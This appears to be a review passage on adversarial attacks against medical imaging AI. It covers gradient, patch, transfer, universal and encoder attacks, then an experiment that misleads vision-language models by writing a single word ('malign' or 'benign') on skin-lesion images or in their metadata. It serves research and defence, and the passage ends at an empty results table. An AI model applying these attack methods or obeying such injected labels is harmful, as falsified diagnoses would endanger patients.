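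The transferred attacks were weaker but still very damaging. The model classified only 0.01% of the retinal photographs correctly. The skin model was the least affected and classified more than a third of its images correctly.

### Adversarial patches and the natural-patch control

PGD needs a new calculation for each image. An adversarial patch needs only one calculation, after which the attacker can paste the same pattern into any image. Finlayson and colleagues computed theirs with a method from 2017:

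$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{X,L,T}\big[\log \Pr(\hat{y} \mid A(p,X,L,T))\big]$$

The function $A$ rotates and rescales the patch $p$ according to $T$, then pastes it into the image $X$ at location $L$. The attack optimizes the patch to make the wrong label $\hat{y}$ as probable as possible on average over all the training images and many positions and angles. No epsilon limits how much a pixel inside the patch may change, so anyone who looks at the image can see the patch. The scale factor was 0.4. If this is a fraction of the image's width, the patch covered at most 16% of the image.

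Pasting almost anything that large over a medical image could hide the disease or confuse the model. The researchers therefore ran a control with "natural" patches. They took the real image that the model had most confidently assigned to the target class, shrank it to the same size, rotated it at random and pasted it in. To make diseased retinas look healthy, for example, they pasted in the retina that the model had most confidently classified as healthy.

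Accuracy stayed between 67.5% and 92.1% with natural patches but fell below 1% with white-box adversarial patches, so most of the damage came from the computed pattern. Natural patches still did more harm than accuracy alone shows, because AUROC fell close to chance, at 0.539 on chest X-rays and 0.482 on skin images. An unbalanced test set would explain how the chest model kept 92.1% accuracy. If about nine in ten of the X-rays are healthy, a model can call nearly all of them healthy and still score around 90%.

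Adversarial patches transferred better than PGD perturbations in two of the three tasks. On the skin task, the transferred patch reduced accuracy to 1.37%, compared with 37.9% for the transferred perturbation.

The experiment added the patches to image files. An ophthalmologist who stuck a patch on a camera lens would find the attack harder, because a pattern that close to the lens would be badly out of focus. Finlayson and colleagues argued, though, that patch attacks are easier in medicine than in traffic. Clinics take images with standard positioning and exposure, whereas a patch meant for a self-driving car has to work from many angles and in changing light.

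### Half a grey level is enough

An attacker needs far less than an epsilon of 0.02. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, trained ResNet-50 models for the same three tasks and varied epsilon from 0.2/255 to 5/255. With an epsilon of 1/255, PGD reduced accuracy from 91.0% to 0% on the retina, from 94.0% to 0% on chest X-rays and from 87.6% to 0.4% on skin. FGSM, which takes only one step, reduced accuracy to 1.2% on the retina, 1.9% on chest X-rays and 30.0% on skin.

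Ma and colleagues scaled their pixels to run from −1 to 1. That range is two units wide, so one grey level of an 8-bit image is 2/255, and an epsilon of 1/255 is half a grey level. An 8-bit file can't store half a grey level. If an attacker saved the perturbed image in such a file, rounding would distort the perturbation or remove it. (Many radiology files have more grey levels than this and could store it.)

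The chest model was also poor at telling collapsed lungs from healthy ones before any attack, with an AUROC of only 0.61 despite its 94% accuracy. The retinal model, with an AUROC of 0.82, is a better test.

### Steep losses and oversized networks

Why would so small a change be enough? Ma and colleagues' answer concerns the steepness of the loss. For a small perturbation, the most an attacker can raise the loss is roughly

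$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta) - L(x)\ \approx\ \epsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

The epsilon an attacker needs to change the model's answer is about the required rise in loss divided by the sum of the gradient's size over all pixels. If the loss is twice as steep, the attacker needs half the epsilon.

The researchers plotted the loss as they moved example images step by step in two adversarial directions, by up to 8/255 in each. One direction came from the model's own gradient and the other from separately trained models. The loss rose very sharply around the medical images and stayed fairly flat around the everyday photographs.

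Ma and colleagues offered two reasons for this. The first was that medical images have rich biological textures, and gradient maps showed that the model was sensitive to unusually large areas of some images. They considered this only a partial explanation, because everyday photographs can have complex textures too. They thought the size of the network mattered more. ResNet-50 was designed to sort everyday photographs into a thousand categories, and here it had to choose between two. The features in its middle layers looked much simpler for medical images than for everyday ones, which suggested that the task didn't need such a large network.

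The plots support the claim about steepness, but Ma and colleagues didn't vary the size of the network, so they couldn't show that size was the cause.

Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022) varied model complexity in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*. They trained five networks from scratch, ten times each: a plain five-layer convolutional network and ResNets with 8, 20, 32 and 50 layers. All five classified 96% to 98% of unaltered chest X-rays correctly. Under a projected gradient descent (PGD) attack, accuracy was 88.4% for the five-layer network, 15.1% for ResNet-8 and 0.8% for ResNet-50. On skin photographs, accuracy under attack was 92.6% for the five-layer network and 43.6% for ResNet-50, and on cross-sectional scans of the retina it was 78.4% and 36.1%.

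This fits Ma and colleagues' explanation, with some reservations. Rodriguez and colleagues reported these results at the epsilon that gave the widest gap between the networks, so the typical gap is smaller. Depth also made little difference among the larger ResNets. On skin, ResNet-50 did slightly better than ResNet-20, which kept 38.2%. The large gap is between the five-layer network and all the ResNets, and they differ in more than depth. The five-layer network has wide filters and lacks the shortcut connections that define a ResNet. It isn't tiny, since its published description works out at about 8.5 million weights in the filters alone. The advice to use a shallower and simpler network may be good, but the experiment doesn't isolate size as the reason.

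### CT, mammography, MRI and pathology slides

Models for other kinds of cancer image are also fragile. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review by Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026), reports that with an epsilon of 0.004, accuracy was 25.6% on CT, 23.9% on mammography and 6.4% on MRI. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this epsilon is one grey level. The MRI model did worst, but with only one model per type of scan, we can't tell whether the scan, the task or the training data was responsible.

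The best evidence that architecture matters comes from pathology. *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* (Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues, 2022) compared a ResNet with a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into small squares and learns which squares are relevant to one another. Both learned to sort kidney cancers into three subtypes from the slides of 897 patients and were tested on slides from 249 patients at another hospital. On unaltered slides they performed nearly equally, with AUROCs of 0.960 for the ResNet and 0.958 for the transformer. At the strongest of the three main PGD settings, the ResNet's AUROC fell to 0.429 and the transformer's only to 0.827.

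The researchers also measured attack success rates on 450 small tiles cut from the slides. They included BiT, a larger ResNet pretrained on more images, to check whether size or pretraining explained the transformer's advantage.

| Epsilon | ResNet | BiT | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 14.4% | 16.2% | 2.2% |
| 0.00075 | 34.7% | 33.8% | 7.3% |
| 0.0015 | 50.2% | 45.6% | 14.4% |
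| 0.1 | 64.0% | 63.3% | 60.9% |

BiT did about as badly as the ordinary ResNet, so size and pretraining probably don't explain why the transformer was more robust. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues found that the transformer's gradients were consistently smaller, as one would expect of a more robust model given the formula for steepness.

The table shows a smaller advantage for transformers than the abstract's "orders of magnitude more robust". An attacker needed an epsilon of 0.0015 to succeed as often against the transformer as 0.00025 did against the ResNet, which is a factor of six. At 0.1 the advantage is almost gone. At this epsilon, two other attacks, Square and AutoAttack, had identical success rates on each model (54.9%, 58.0% and 55.8%). That looks like a ceiling, probably set by how many tiles the models had classified correctly before the attack.

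In a blinded test by Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues, observers on average noticed the perturbation only once epsilon reached 0.19 for the ResNet and 0.13 for the transformer. An attack at 0.1 would therefore escape the average observer, although the researchers thought that level had little practical relevance because it was at the threshold of human perception. At 0.1, the attack worked nearly as well on the transformer as on the ResNet.

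### Newer and smaller models

Vision transformers have since become the usual basis for large pathology models, which researchers pretrain on up to millions of slides and adapt to many tasks. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* cites several targeted attacks designed for transformers. Some exploit the attention mechanism, which links every part of the image to every other part.

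Developers also compress models to run on phones or portable microscopes, usually by rounding each weight from a 32-bit number to an 8-bit one. This rounding might conceivably weaken an attack too. Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem (2026), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, tested this on models that detect malaria parasites in images of single blood cells. Their main model was Swin-Tiny, a transformer that compares squares within small windows of the image. Compression shrank it from 110 to 28 megabytes and lowered its accuracy by only 0.11 percentage points.

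Compression helped Swin-Tiny withstand FGSM but not PGD. Under FGSM, the compressed model kept 68.0% accuracy and the uncompressed one only 15.0%. Under 20 steps of PGD with an epsilon of 0.03, the compressed model's accuracy fell to 0.00%, as did that of ViT-Tiny, a standard transformer, and MobileNetV3, a small convolutional network popular on phones. Hasan and colleagues attribute the FGSM result to gradient masking, in which the gradient at the original image is a poor guide to where the loss is high. Gradient masking defeats FGSM's single step but not PGD's repeated steps.

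According to the published procedure, the researchers computed the attacks on the uncompressed model and then tested the compressed model on the resulting images. This mismatch may account for some of the 68.0%. It doesn't weaken the PGD result, because an attack on the compressed model itself could not push accuracy below zero.

A test that uses only FGSM can therefore understate the damage an attacker could do. Gabriel and Yusuf (2026), in *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, used this single-step attack on a chest X-ray model that distinguishes COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal lungs. Accuracy on 150 images fell from 89.3% to 62.0% at an epsilon of 0.021, and to 34.7%, about chance for three classes, at an epsilon of 0.3. PGD would very likely have brought accuracy close to zero at a much smaller epsilon.

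### Image tokenizers

Instead of working on pixels directly, some recent medical models use a tokenizer to turn the image into a short sequence of codes, much as a language model's tokenizer splits text into pieces. An encoder converts the image into vectors, and a quantizer replaces each vector with a code, usually the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. A classifier can use the codes directly, as can a vision-language model that answers questions about the scan. Alternatively, a decoder can rebuild an image from the codes for an ordinary classifier.

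In *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026) attacked four tokenizers on chest X-rays, retinal photographs and skin photographs. They first ran PGD on the ordinary classifiers without a tokenizer. AUROC fell to 0.00 at every epsilon they tried, even a quarter of a grey level, the smallest, so convolutional classifiers are evidently no harder to attack in 2026 than they were in 2018.

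With the tokenizer in place, the damage depended on how the downstream model used the codes. At an epsilon of one grey level, an attack that used the correct diagnosis and the gradients of the whole system cut AUROC on rebuilt images from 0.85–0.95 to 0.013 or less. The same perturbed images did much less harm to a classifier that read the codes, which kept an AUROC of 0.74–0.78.

Another attack used only the tokenizer's published weights. It pushed each vector away from its correct code and kept pushing after the code had changed. The rebuilt images remained usable, with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.92, but for MedITok, a tokenizer pretrained on medical images, AUROC on the codes fell from 0.919 to 0.239.

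The damage depends on how far the attack moves the vectors, not simply on whether the codes change. When the attack was set to stop pushing as soon as a code had changed, it altered 99.3% of MedITok's codes, but AUROC only fell to 0.868. Neighbouring codes in the codebook presumably mean nearly the same thing, so swapping one for another does little damage.

Loughzali and colleagues then tried the attack on LLaVA-Med, a vision-language model that used MedITok to process images. They raised epsilon to four grey levels and compared 99 answers before and after the attack. Only 1% were still correct. The model's errors included reporting advanced diabetic retinopathy in a healthy retina, classifying a malignant skin lesion as benign, and identifying one retina as an abdomen with a liver in it. The attacker needed neither the question nor the language model's weights. The experiment used only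 20 images from each collection and one vision-language model, but the effect was too large to attribute to chance.

### Is medicine more vulnerable?

Ma and colleagues concluded that medical images are much easier to attack than everyday photographs, and later papers, including those by Rodriguez and colleagues and by Gabriel and Yusuf, often repeat this as a finding. Ma and colleagues' main evidence was that their own attacks succeeded with an epsilon below 1/255, whereas attacks on everyday photographs "often require" more than 8/255.

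The second number comes from another team's experiment with targeted attacks, in which the attacker must produce one particular wrong label. Ma and colleagues ran untargeted attacks, in which any wrong label will do. With two classes, the two kinds of attack are the same because there is only one wrong label. With the thousand categories of ImageNet, the standard collection of everyday photographs, it is much harder to make a model label a cat as a fire engine than as another kind of cat.

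Another of their experiments makes this problem worse. They trained chest X-ray models with two, three and four classes and attacked them with an epsilon of 0.3/255. Accuracy under FGSM was 16.3%, 10.1% and 3.0%, so untargeted attacks got easier as the number of classes grew. If that trend continues, a model with a thousand classes should be even easier to attack. A fair comparison would use untargeted attacks on both sides, and might well shrink the gap or even reverse it.

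Papers scale pixel values differently, which makes their results even harder to compare. The table converts the epsilons in this section to grey levels of an 8-bit image.

| Source | Epsilon | Grey levels if the scale is 0 to 1 | Grey levels if the scale is −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finlayson and colleagues | 0.02 | 5.1 | 2.6 |
| Ma and colleagues | 1/255 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Borra and colleagues | 0.004 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
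| Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues | 0.0015 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Hasan and colleagues | 0.03 | 7.7 | 3.8 |
| Loughzali and colleagues | 2/255 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Ma and colleagues scaled their pixels from −1 to 1, as did Loughzali and colleagues, so the last column applies to both. Finlayson and colleagues didn't state their scale, so the size of their perturbations is uncertain by a factor of two. Rodriguez and colleagues gave epsilons of up to 10 for images that ran from 0 to 1. On that scale, an epsilon of 1 would let the attacker replace the whole image, so they presumably meant grey levels. Gabriel and Yusuf divided their pixel values by about 0.225 before giving them to the model. If they added the perturbation after that step, their epsilon of 0.021 was about 1.2 grey levels, not 5.4.

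The mismatch between targeted and untargeted attacks is a more serious objection to Ma and colleagues' claim than the difference in scale. Scale alone doesn't overturn the claim, and if the 8/255 figure for everyday photographs refers to ordinary grey levels, correcting for scale would widen the gap from a factor of eight to sixteen.

The damage also varies so much with the task and the network within medicine that a general statement about "medical images" doesn't predict very much. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues also trained a ResNet to distinguish two subtypes of stomach cancer, and the PGD setting that left an AUROC of 0.429 on kidney cancer left 0.000 on stomach cancer. The stomach task was harder to begin with (the AUROC on unaltered slides was 0.782). Rodriguez and colleagues saw accuracies from 0.4% to 88.4% on the same X-rays with different networks.

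The tokenizers MedITok and UniTok have the same architecture, but MedITok was pretrained on medical images and UniTok on general ones. The attack that lowered MedITok's AUROC on the codes from 0.919 to 0.239 lowered UniTok's from 0.907 to 0.721. Both were tested on medical images, so the type of test image doesn't explain the difference. Medical pretraining was associated with greater fragility, though Loughzali and colleagues warn that the two tokenizers may differ in other aspects of their training.

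None of these studies trained the same network on two kinds of everyday object and on two diagnoses, with equally many images, to compare the smallest perturbation that changes each answer. Without that comparison, the claim that medical models are more vulnerable than models of everyday objects is a reasonable hypothesis with weak support. There is much stronger evidence that ordinary medical classifiers, trained without any defence, fail at changes of about one grey level.

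### What a worst case means

A white-box attack finds one harmful perturbation per image, and there may be worse ones. The model's accuracy under the attack is therefore an upper limit on its accuracy against the best possible attacker with the same epsilon. If accuracy falls to 0%, no other attack at that epsilon can lower it further. Higher accuracy may only mean that the attack was poor, as was the case when the compressed malaria model scored 68%.

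These experiments don't measure how often attacks happen. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and an attacker with the weights alters one image in a million. Even if every attack succeeds, overall accuracy falls by less than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point. The experiments start with an attacker who already has a motive, the weights and a chance to alter the model's input. The weights are the easiest of these to get where developers publish them, as they did for MedITok. Ma and colleagues themselves expected such perturbations to have "very limited impact" on diagnosis where medical experts are involved.

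Gabriel and Yusuf suggest that clinical models may already be failing as they do under attack, without any attacker, because differences between scanners, image compression and faulty transmission change pixels by similar amounts. Loughzali and colleagues make a similar point. But random changes mostly cancel out, as in the coin-toss example. Random noise of the same size as Loughzali and colleagues' attack did not harm LLaVA-Med's performance, even though it changed 75% of the codes. Hasan and colleagues' compressed Swin-Tiny still classified 98.2% of the cells correctly at the heaviest blur they tested.

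## What can an attacker do without access to the model?

Without a model's weights, an attacker can't compute its gradients and so can't run FGSM or PGD on it directly. The attacker can still prepare a perturbation on a surrogate model and rely on it transferring to the target, use one universal perturbation for many images, or query the target repeatedly and learn from its outputs. If the target is a vision-language model, a much easier option is to write a misleading word on the image or into its file.

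### Transfer between two networks

Bortsova and colleagues tested transfer in three specialties, with 88,702 retinal photographs, 112,120 chest X-rays and 327,680 small patches from pathology slides of lymph nodes. The models had to detect diabetic retinopathy, 14 kinds of chest abnormality, and cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. Each used one of two common convolutional architectures, Inception-v3 or DenseNet-121. The attacker could alter the target model's input image but could not query the model, and aimed to cause any wrong answer.

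The researchers tried epsilons from 0.01 to 0.06 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1, or roughly one to eight grey levels. After inspecting a subset of the images by eye, they chose 0.02, about two and a half grey levels, because it was the largest change that still looked subtle in all three specialties. At 0.02 they could already see the perturbation on X-rays but hardly noticed it on retinal photographs and slides.

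A control experiment tested whether noise of this size would confuse a classifier whatever its pattern. It shuffled each transferred perturbation's values at random among the pixels, which keeps the amount of change but destroys the pattern. On retinal photographs, models without pre-training had an AUROC of 0.86. A transferred FGSM attack reduced it to 0.44, but the shuffled version reduced it only to 0.85. At the largest epsilon, shuffled FGSM noise reduced it to 0.73, so part of the damage there came from image corruption.

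PGD left the target model with an AUROC of 0.56 on the same retinal photographs, so the single-step attack transferred better, even though PGD is usually stronger in white-box attacks. PGD's many small steps probably fit the perturbation to quirks of the surrogate that the target doesn't share.

### Why shared pre-training helps the attacker

Developers can start training from random weights (random initialization) instead of a network pretrained on ImageNet. Bortsova and colleagues trained target and surrogate models both ways. The table gives the target's AUROC at an epsilon of 0.02, averaged over FGSM and PGD, with both models trained on the same images.

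| Target and surrogate | Retina | Chest X-ray | Pathology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained target, no attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Both pretrained, same architecture | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Both pretrained, different architectures | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Only the target pretrained, same architecture | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Randomly initialized target, no attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Both randomly initialized, same architecture | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
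| Both randomly initialized, different architectures | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

The attacker reduced the retinal model's AUROC to 0.00 without access to its weights by training a surrogate network with the same architecture from the same starting point. When the surrogate had a different architecture, the attack still reduced the AUROC to 0.24. A surrogate without pre-training made the attack much less effective, and the pretrained retinal model kept an AUROC of 0.80.

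These results help explain why Finlayson and colleagues' transferred attacks were so effective in 2018. The surrogate models had the same architecture and pre-training as the targets and, according to Bortsova and colleagues, the same training data.

A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each diagnosis, and a perturbation transfers if it moves the image across a boundary in both the surrogate and the target. Two networks that start from identical pretrained weights may well end up with similar boundaries. But Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121 can't start from identical weights, and pre-training still helped the attack on retinal and chest images. Bortsova and colleagues therefore suspected that both networks kept some of the visual features they had learned from ImageNet. As support, they noted that pre-training helped the attack most in the specialties where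 it most improved diagnosis, though three specialties are few for a correlation. Pre-training raised the AUROC on unaltered images by 0.08 for the retina, by 0.03 for the chest and not at all for pathology.

In pathology, pre-training protected the model. When the attacker's model and the target had the same architecture, the target's AUROC under attack was 0.61 if both were pretrained and 0.41 if both were randomly initialized. With different architectures, the figures were 0.75 and 0.71, so most of the effect disappeared. A developer can't assume that pre-training increases the risk in every specialty.

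Bortsova and colleagues also used their results to question Ma and colleagues' claim that medical systems are easy to attack. They argued that in the black-box setting, the perturbation became visible before the attack reached full strength. That is true of their tests across different epsilons, which used only randomly initialized models. It doesn't fit the pretrained retinal models, whose AUROC fell to zero at an epsilon where the researchers found the perturbation almost imperceptible.

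### What if the hospital keeps its training images private?

An outside attacker often can't get the images a hospital used to train its model. Bortsova and colleagues simulated this by splitting each training collection into halves with no patients in common and training the surrogate on the half the target had not seen. With randomly initialized models of the same architecture, this weakened the attack. The target's AUROC under attack rose from 0.44 to 0.56 for the retinal model, from 0.41 to 0.67 for the pathology model and from 0.48 to 0.56 for the chest model. When the surrogate had only a quarter of the whole collection, the retinal model's AUROC under attack was 0.75.

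Changing the architecture as well as the training data gave the retinal model some further protection (0.66 instead of 0.56). For chest X-rays and pathology slides, a different architecture alone weakened the attack so much that different training data added little protection.

The experiment closest to real hospital conditions used a small private data set. The target model learned from only 3,906 retinal photographs, and the surrogate learned from 39,028 photographs of other patients. Without pre-training, the attack barely changed the target's AUROC, which went from 0.61 to 0.60. But a model with an AUROC of 0.61 is too inaccurate to be of much use, so there is little reason to attack it. Pre-training raised the AUROC to 0.88 before the attack. The attack then reduced it to 0.13 when the surrogate had the same architecture as the target, and to 0.45 when it had a different one.

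A hospital with a few thousand retinal photographs needs pre-training to get a useful model, but pre-training removes most of the protection it would get from private data. The drop in performance was smaller in other specialties, from 0.69 to 0.58 for the small pretrained chest model and from 0.79 to 0.73 for the pathology model.

The simulation may overstate the danger from outsiders because both sets of patients came from the same collection. A real outsider's images would probably come from different scanners and be labeled by different doctors, which should weaken transfer further. An employee with access to the hospital's own archive would do better than an outsider.

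Bortsova and colleagues advised developers to withhold the architecture, the initialization and the details of the training data for any system that somebody might want to manipulate, while still publishing how they evaluated it. They also suggested using unusual architectures where performance allows, and intended all these measures to supplement explicit defences. Hiding the starting network probably gives little protection, because only a handful are in common use and an attacker could train a surrogate from each.

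Newer attacks try to make transfer more reliable. *LatAtk* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) attacked skin and retinal classifiers with perturbations confined to the diseased area. One network outlines the lesion, and another generates a perturbation that changes the surrogate's class activation map, a heat map of the regions that most influence its output. Different networks have to use the lesion to make the diagnosis, so a perturbation that disrupts how the surrogate uses it has a fair chance of disrupting the target too. The paper reported better transfer than the established methods it compared.

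### One perturbation for every image

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that the attacker adds to any image, like the adversarial patch but faint and spread over the whole picture. If $C(x)$ is the model's answer for image $x$, the attacker looks for a perturbation $\rho$ that keeps within a size limit $\xi$ and changes as many answers as possible:

$$\|\rho\|_p \le \xi, \qquad R_f = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} I\big(C(x+\rho) \neq C(x)\big)$$

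$R_f$ is the fooling rate, the share of images in the set $X$ for which the model's answer changes, including images it originally misclassified. ($I$ is 1 when the answer changes and 0 when it doesn't.) A common algorithm starts with no perturbation and goes through a large set of images in random order. When the current pattern doesn't fool the model on an image, the algorithm adds a small FGSM step for that image and trims the total perturbation back to the limit.

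Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022) showed in *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* that an attacker can compute universal perturbations from everyday photographs instead of medical images. They used 100,000 photographs to compute each perturbation and attacked models for skin lesions, cross-sectional scans of the retina and chest X-rays, all pretrained on ImageNet. They reasoned that medical training changes a pretrained network only slightly, so the network should react to a perturbation on an everyday photograph much as it does to one on an X-ray.

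The perturbations were small, with a magnitude 4% of the average image's for skin and chest images and 8% for retinal scans. Against Inception-v3, they reached fooling rates of about 80% on skin images, 40–60% on retinal scans and 50% on chest images. Perturbations made from the models' own training images worked better, and random ones worked much worse.

The 50% figure for chest X-rays understates the harm. Half of the test patients had pneumonia, and the perturbation pushed most images towards "normal". This changed few answers for the healthy patients, but it hid the disease in most of those with pneumonia.

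When Minagi and colleagues aimed for "normal", Inception-v3 gave that answer for 97.6% of the X-rays, compared with 55.7% under a random perturbation. Aiming for "pneumonia" succeeded on only 60.0%, compared with 45.0% under a random one. The X-ray model already classified about 80% of everyday photographs as pneumonia, so the algorithm had few images left to learn from. Success also depended on the network: with a perturbation meant to produce "melanoma", Inception-v3 gave that answer for 97.1% of the skin images, but VGG16, an older network, did so for only 10.5%, about the same as with random noise.

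The researchers then trained Inception-v3 from random initialization and doubled the permitted perturbation size. Perturbations made from everyday photographs still had fooling rates of 50.0% on skin images, 75.3% on retinal scans and 22.2% on chest images. On the retinal scans, they worked as well as perturbations made from the model's own training images, so pre-training can't be the whole explanation.

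Minagi and colleagues' attack needs no patient data, but it isn't fully black-box, because the algorithm computes gradients with the target's weights. They argued that an attacker could realistically have the weights without the images, because many medical models are open source and hospitals sometimes share models instead of patients' images. A hospital that publishes its model's weights therefore can't rely on the privacy of its images for protection. They also thought that an attacker might use the public network that a closed model started from to estimate its weights, but they didn't test this.

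### Learning from the model's answers

An attacker who can submit images and see the output can do without a surrogate. If the model returns probabilities, the attacker can calculate the loss $L$ and estimate the gradient by nudging one pixel at a time:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + h\,e_i) - L(x - h\,e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $h$ is a small change in brightness and $e_i$ picks out pixel $i$. Each pixel takes two queries, so a single PGD step on a greyscale image of 224 × 224 pixels takes 100,352 queries. Practical methods use fewer queries by changing many pixels at once and keeping the changes that raise the loss. The Square attack works this way, and it matched the mostly gradient-based AutoAttack on Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues' pathology models.

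An attacker can also use queries to improve a surrogate. The attacker has the target label a set of images, trains a surrogate on those labels, and attacks by transfer. Some hybrid methods develop most of the attack on a surrogate and query the target only to correct for differences between the two models, according to Li and colleagues.

Whether a query attack is practical depends on how the attacker reaches the model. A doctor who uses the model at work, or anyone who owns a copy of the software, might be able to run thousands of images through it. A clinic that sends images to an insurer gets one answer per claim, probably just "paid" or "denied", and a long series of nearly identical images of one mole would look strange. Providers who try different billing codes to see which ones get paid are already running a slow query attack by hand, but there are far fewer possible codes than possible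 images. For these reasons, many researchers, including Bortsova and colleagues, study attackers who never query the target model.

### Shared image encoders

A vision-language model typically has three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors, a small projector translates these into a form that the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. Developers often take the encoder from a public model such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pairs of images and captions. An attacker can download the encoder and attack it alone:

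$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\ 1 - \cos\big(f(I+\delta),\, f(I)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the encoder, $I$ is the image, and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The attack makes the encoder's description of the altered image as different as possible from its description of the original. If the victim uses the same encoder, its language model receives the distorted description whatever question the user asks. This goes a step beyond shared pre-training, because some developers reuse the public encoder without retraining it. Loughzali and colleagues' attack on LLaVA-Med also relied on a public component, the tokenizer.

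In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) used everyday photographs to compare attacks on models with similar and different encoders. One older attack, computed on a CLIP encoder, succeeded on 97.0% of images against OpenFlamingo, whose encoder has the same design. It succeeded on 24.2% against Qwen2.5-VL and 24.6% against InternVL3, which have their own encoders. LLaVA's encoder is also closely related to the CLIP encoder, but the attack succeeded on only 41.8% of images, so a similar encoder helps but does not guarantee success.

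The attack may fail because the perturbation does not disturb a different encoder, or because it disturbs the encoder in places that the language model does not use. Zhang and colleagues compared the fifth of an image that was most important to each model. They measured overlap by dividing the area selected for both models by the total area selected for either. Two random selections would score about 0.11. LLaVA and the CLIP encoder scored 0.112, and two different encoders scored between 0.095 and 0.156, so the overlap was close to what chance would produce.

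### Should the attack target the background or the disease?

Zhang and colleagues concluded that an attacker should concentrate on the parts of an image that a caption would mention. Their method has GPT-4o write a short caption, uses CLIP to locate the regions that match it, and allows larger changes there. They set epsilon, the limit on pixel changes, to 8/255 on average over the image, so pixels in the matching regions can change by more.

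They tested the method on 100 chest X-rays from a public COVID-19 collection, divided equally among normal lungs, COVID-19, viral pneumonia and other lung opacities. They attacked GPT-4.1, which was prompted to act as a radiologist and choose one of the four diagnoses, and reported a success rate of 61%. In one example, GPT-4.1 correctly reported lung opacity on the original image with high confidence. On the altered image, it reported COVID-19, also with high confidence, and described patches in the outer and lower lungs consistent with that diagnosis.

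The 61% is hard to interpret because Zhang and colleagues didn't report how many of the unaltered X-rays GPT-4.1 diagnosed correctly. Elsewhere they count only answers that were correct before the attack, but here they count any wrong diagnosis as a success, which may inflate the figure. They also didn't test random noise of the same size.

Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *When Background Matters*, took the opposite approach and left the diseased area untouched. Their method, MedFocusLeak, first has a language model write a plausible but wrong diagnosis. A segmentation model outlines the part of the scan that matters, and the attack picks ten large square patches from the rest. It then runs 300 steps of PGD inside those patches, with an epsilon of 16/255, to make four CLIP encoders see something closer to the false diagnosis. An additional loss term draws the model's attention away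 from the disease:

$$L_{\text{attn}} = \log A_{\text{fg}} - \log A_{\text{bg}}$$

$A_{\text{fg}}$ is the surrogate's total attention on the diagnostic region, and $A_{\text{bg}}$ is its attention on the altered background. The attack minimizes this loss.

Ghosh and colleagues tested 1,000 images, including X-rays, CT and MRI scans, mammograms, ultrasound images and skin photographs. A language model graded how far each answer had moved toward a plausible wrong diagnosis, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.79 for InternVL, 0.75 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.68 for BioMedLlama-Vision, a medical model. These scores are not success rates, so they can't be compared with the 61% for GPT-4.1.

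Without the additional loss term, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.55 on Qwen2.5-VL and from 0.46 to 0.27 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a separate test on 100 chest X-rays, where any wrong class counted as a success, MedFocusLeak succeeded more than 90% of the time against BioMedLlama-Vision.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and MedVLM-R1, which both reason step by step before they answer, had lower scores than the three models above. Ghosh and colleagues took this as a sign that reasoning models resist attack better. They may be right, but they didn't compare the same model with and without reasoning. An encoder that differs more from CLIP would also lower the score.

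MedFocusLeak confines its changes to the image background partly to hide them from clinicians. Three medical interns, supervised by a senior expert, rated the quality of the altered images at 3.5, compared with 3.1 and 1.5 for two older attacks. Pathology slides have little background, so Ghosh and colleagues expected the attack to be weaker on them.

The two groups disagree about where a perturbation transfers best. Zhang and colleagues found that changes to the background contribute little, but MedFocusLeak, which alters only the background, outperformed attacks that alter the whole image. The first finding comes from everyday photographs and the second from medical images. MedFocusLeak also uses a loss that steers attention to the altered patches, which may make up for a poor location. Neither group ran the same attack on both regions of the same scans, which would show which location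 transfers better. MedFocusLeak's results do weaken the common assumption that leaving a tumour unaltered keeps the model's answer tied to it.

### A single word on the image or in the file

All the attacks so far need some computation. Vision-language models also read text in images, and an attacker can exploit this with any program that edits pictures. Researchers call it prompt injection when text hidden in the input changes what the model does. (An attacker with access to training could also plant a backdoor in such a model.)

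Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, had already demonstrated prompt injection on several kinds of cancer image. Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, tested whether one word was enough to mislead a model. They used 52 magnified photographs of skin lesions, half showing harmless moles and half invasive melanomas, all confirmed under the microscope. They wrote "malign" in small letters in a corner of each mole photograph and "benign" on each melanoma photograph. In a second version they put the word in the metadata, the descriptive data stored in the image file, and in a third they did both.

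In April 2026 they submitted every version three times to Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 through the ordinary web interfaces. The table shows the share of correct answers out of 156.

| Version of the image | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
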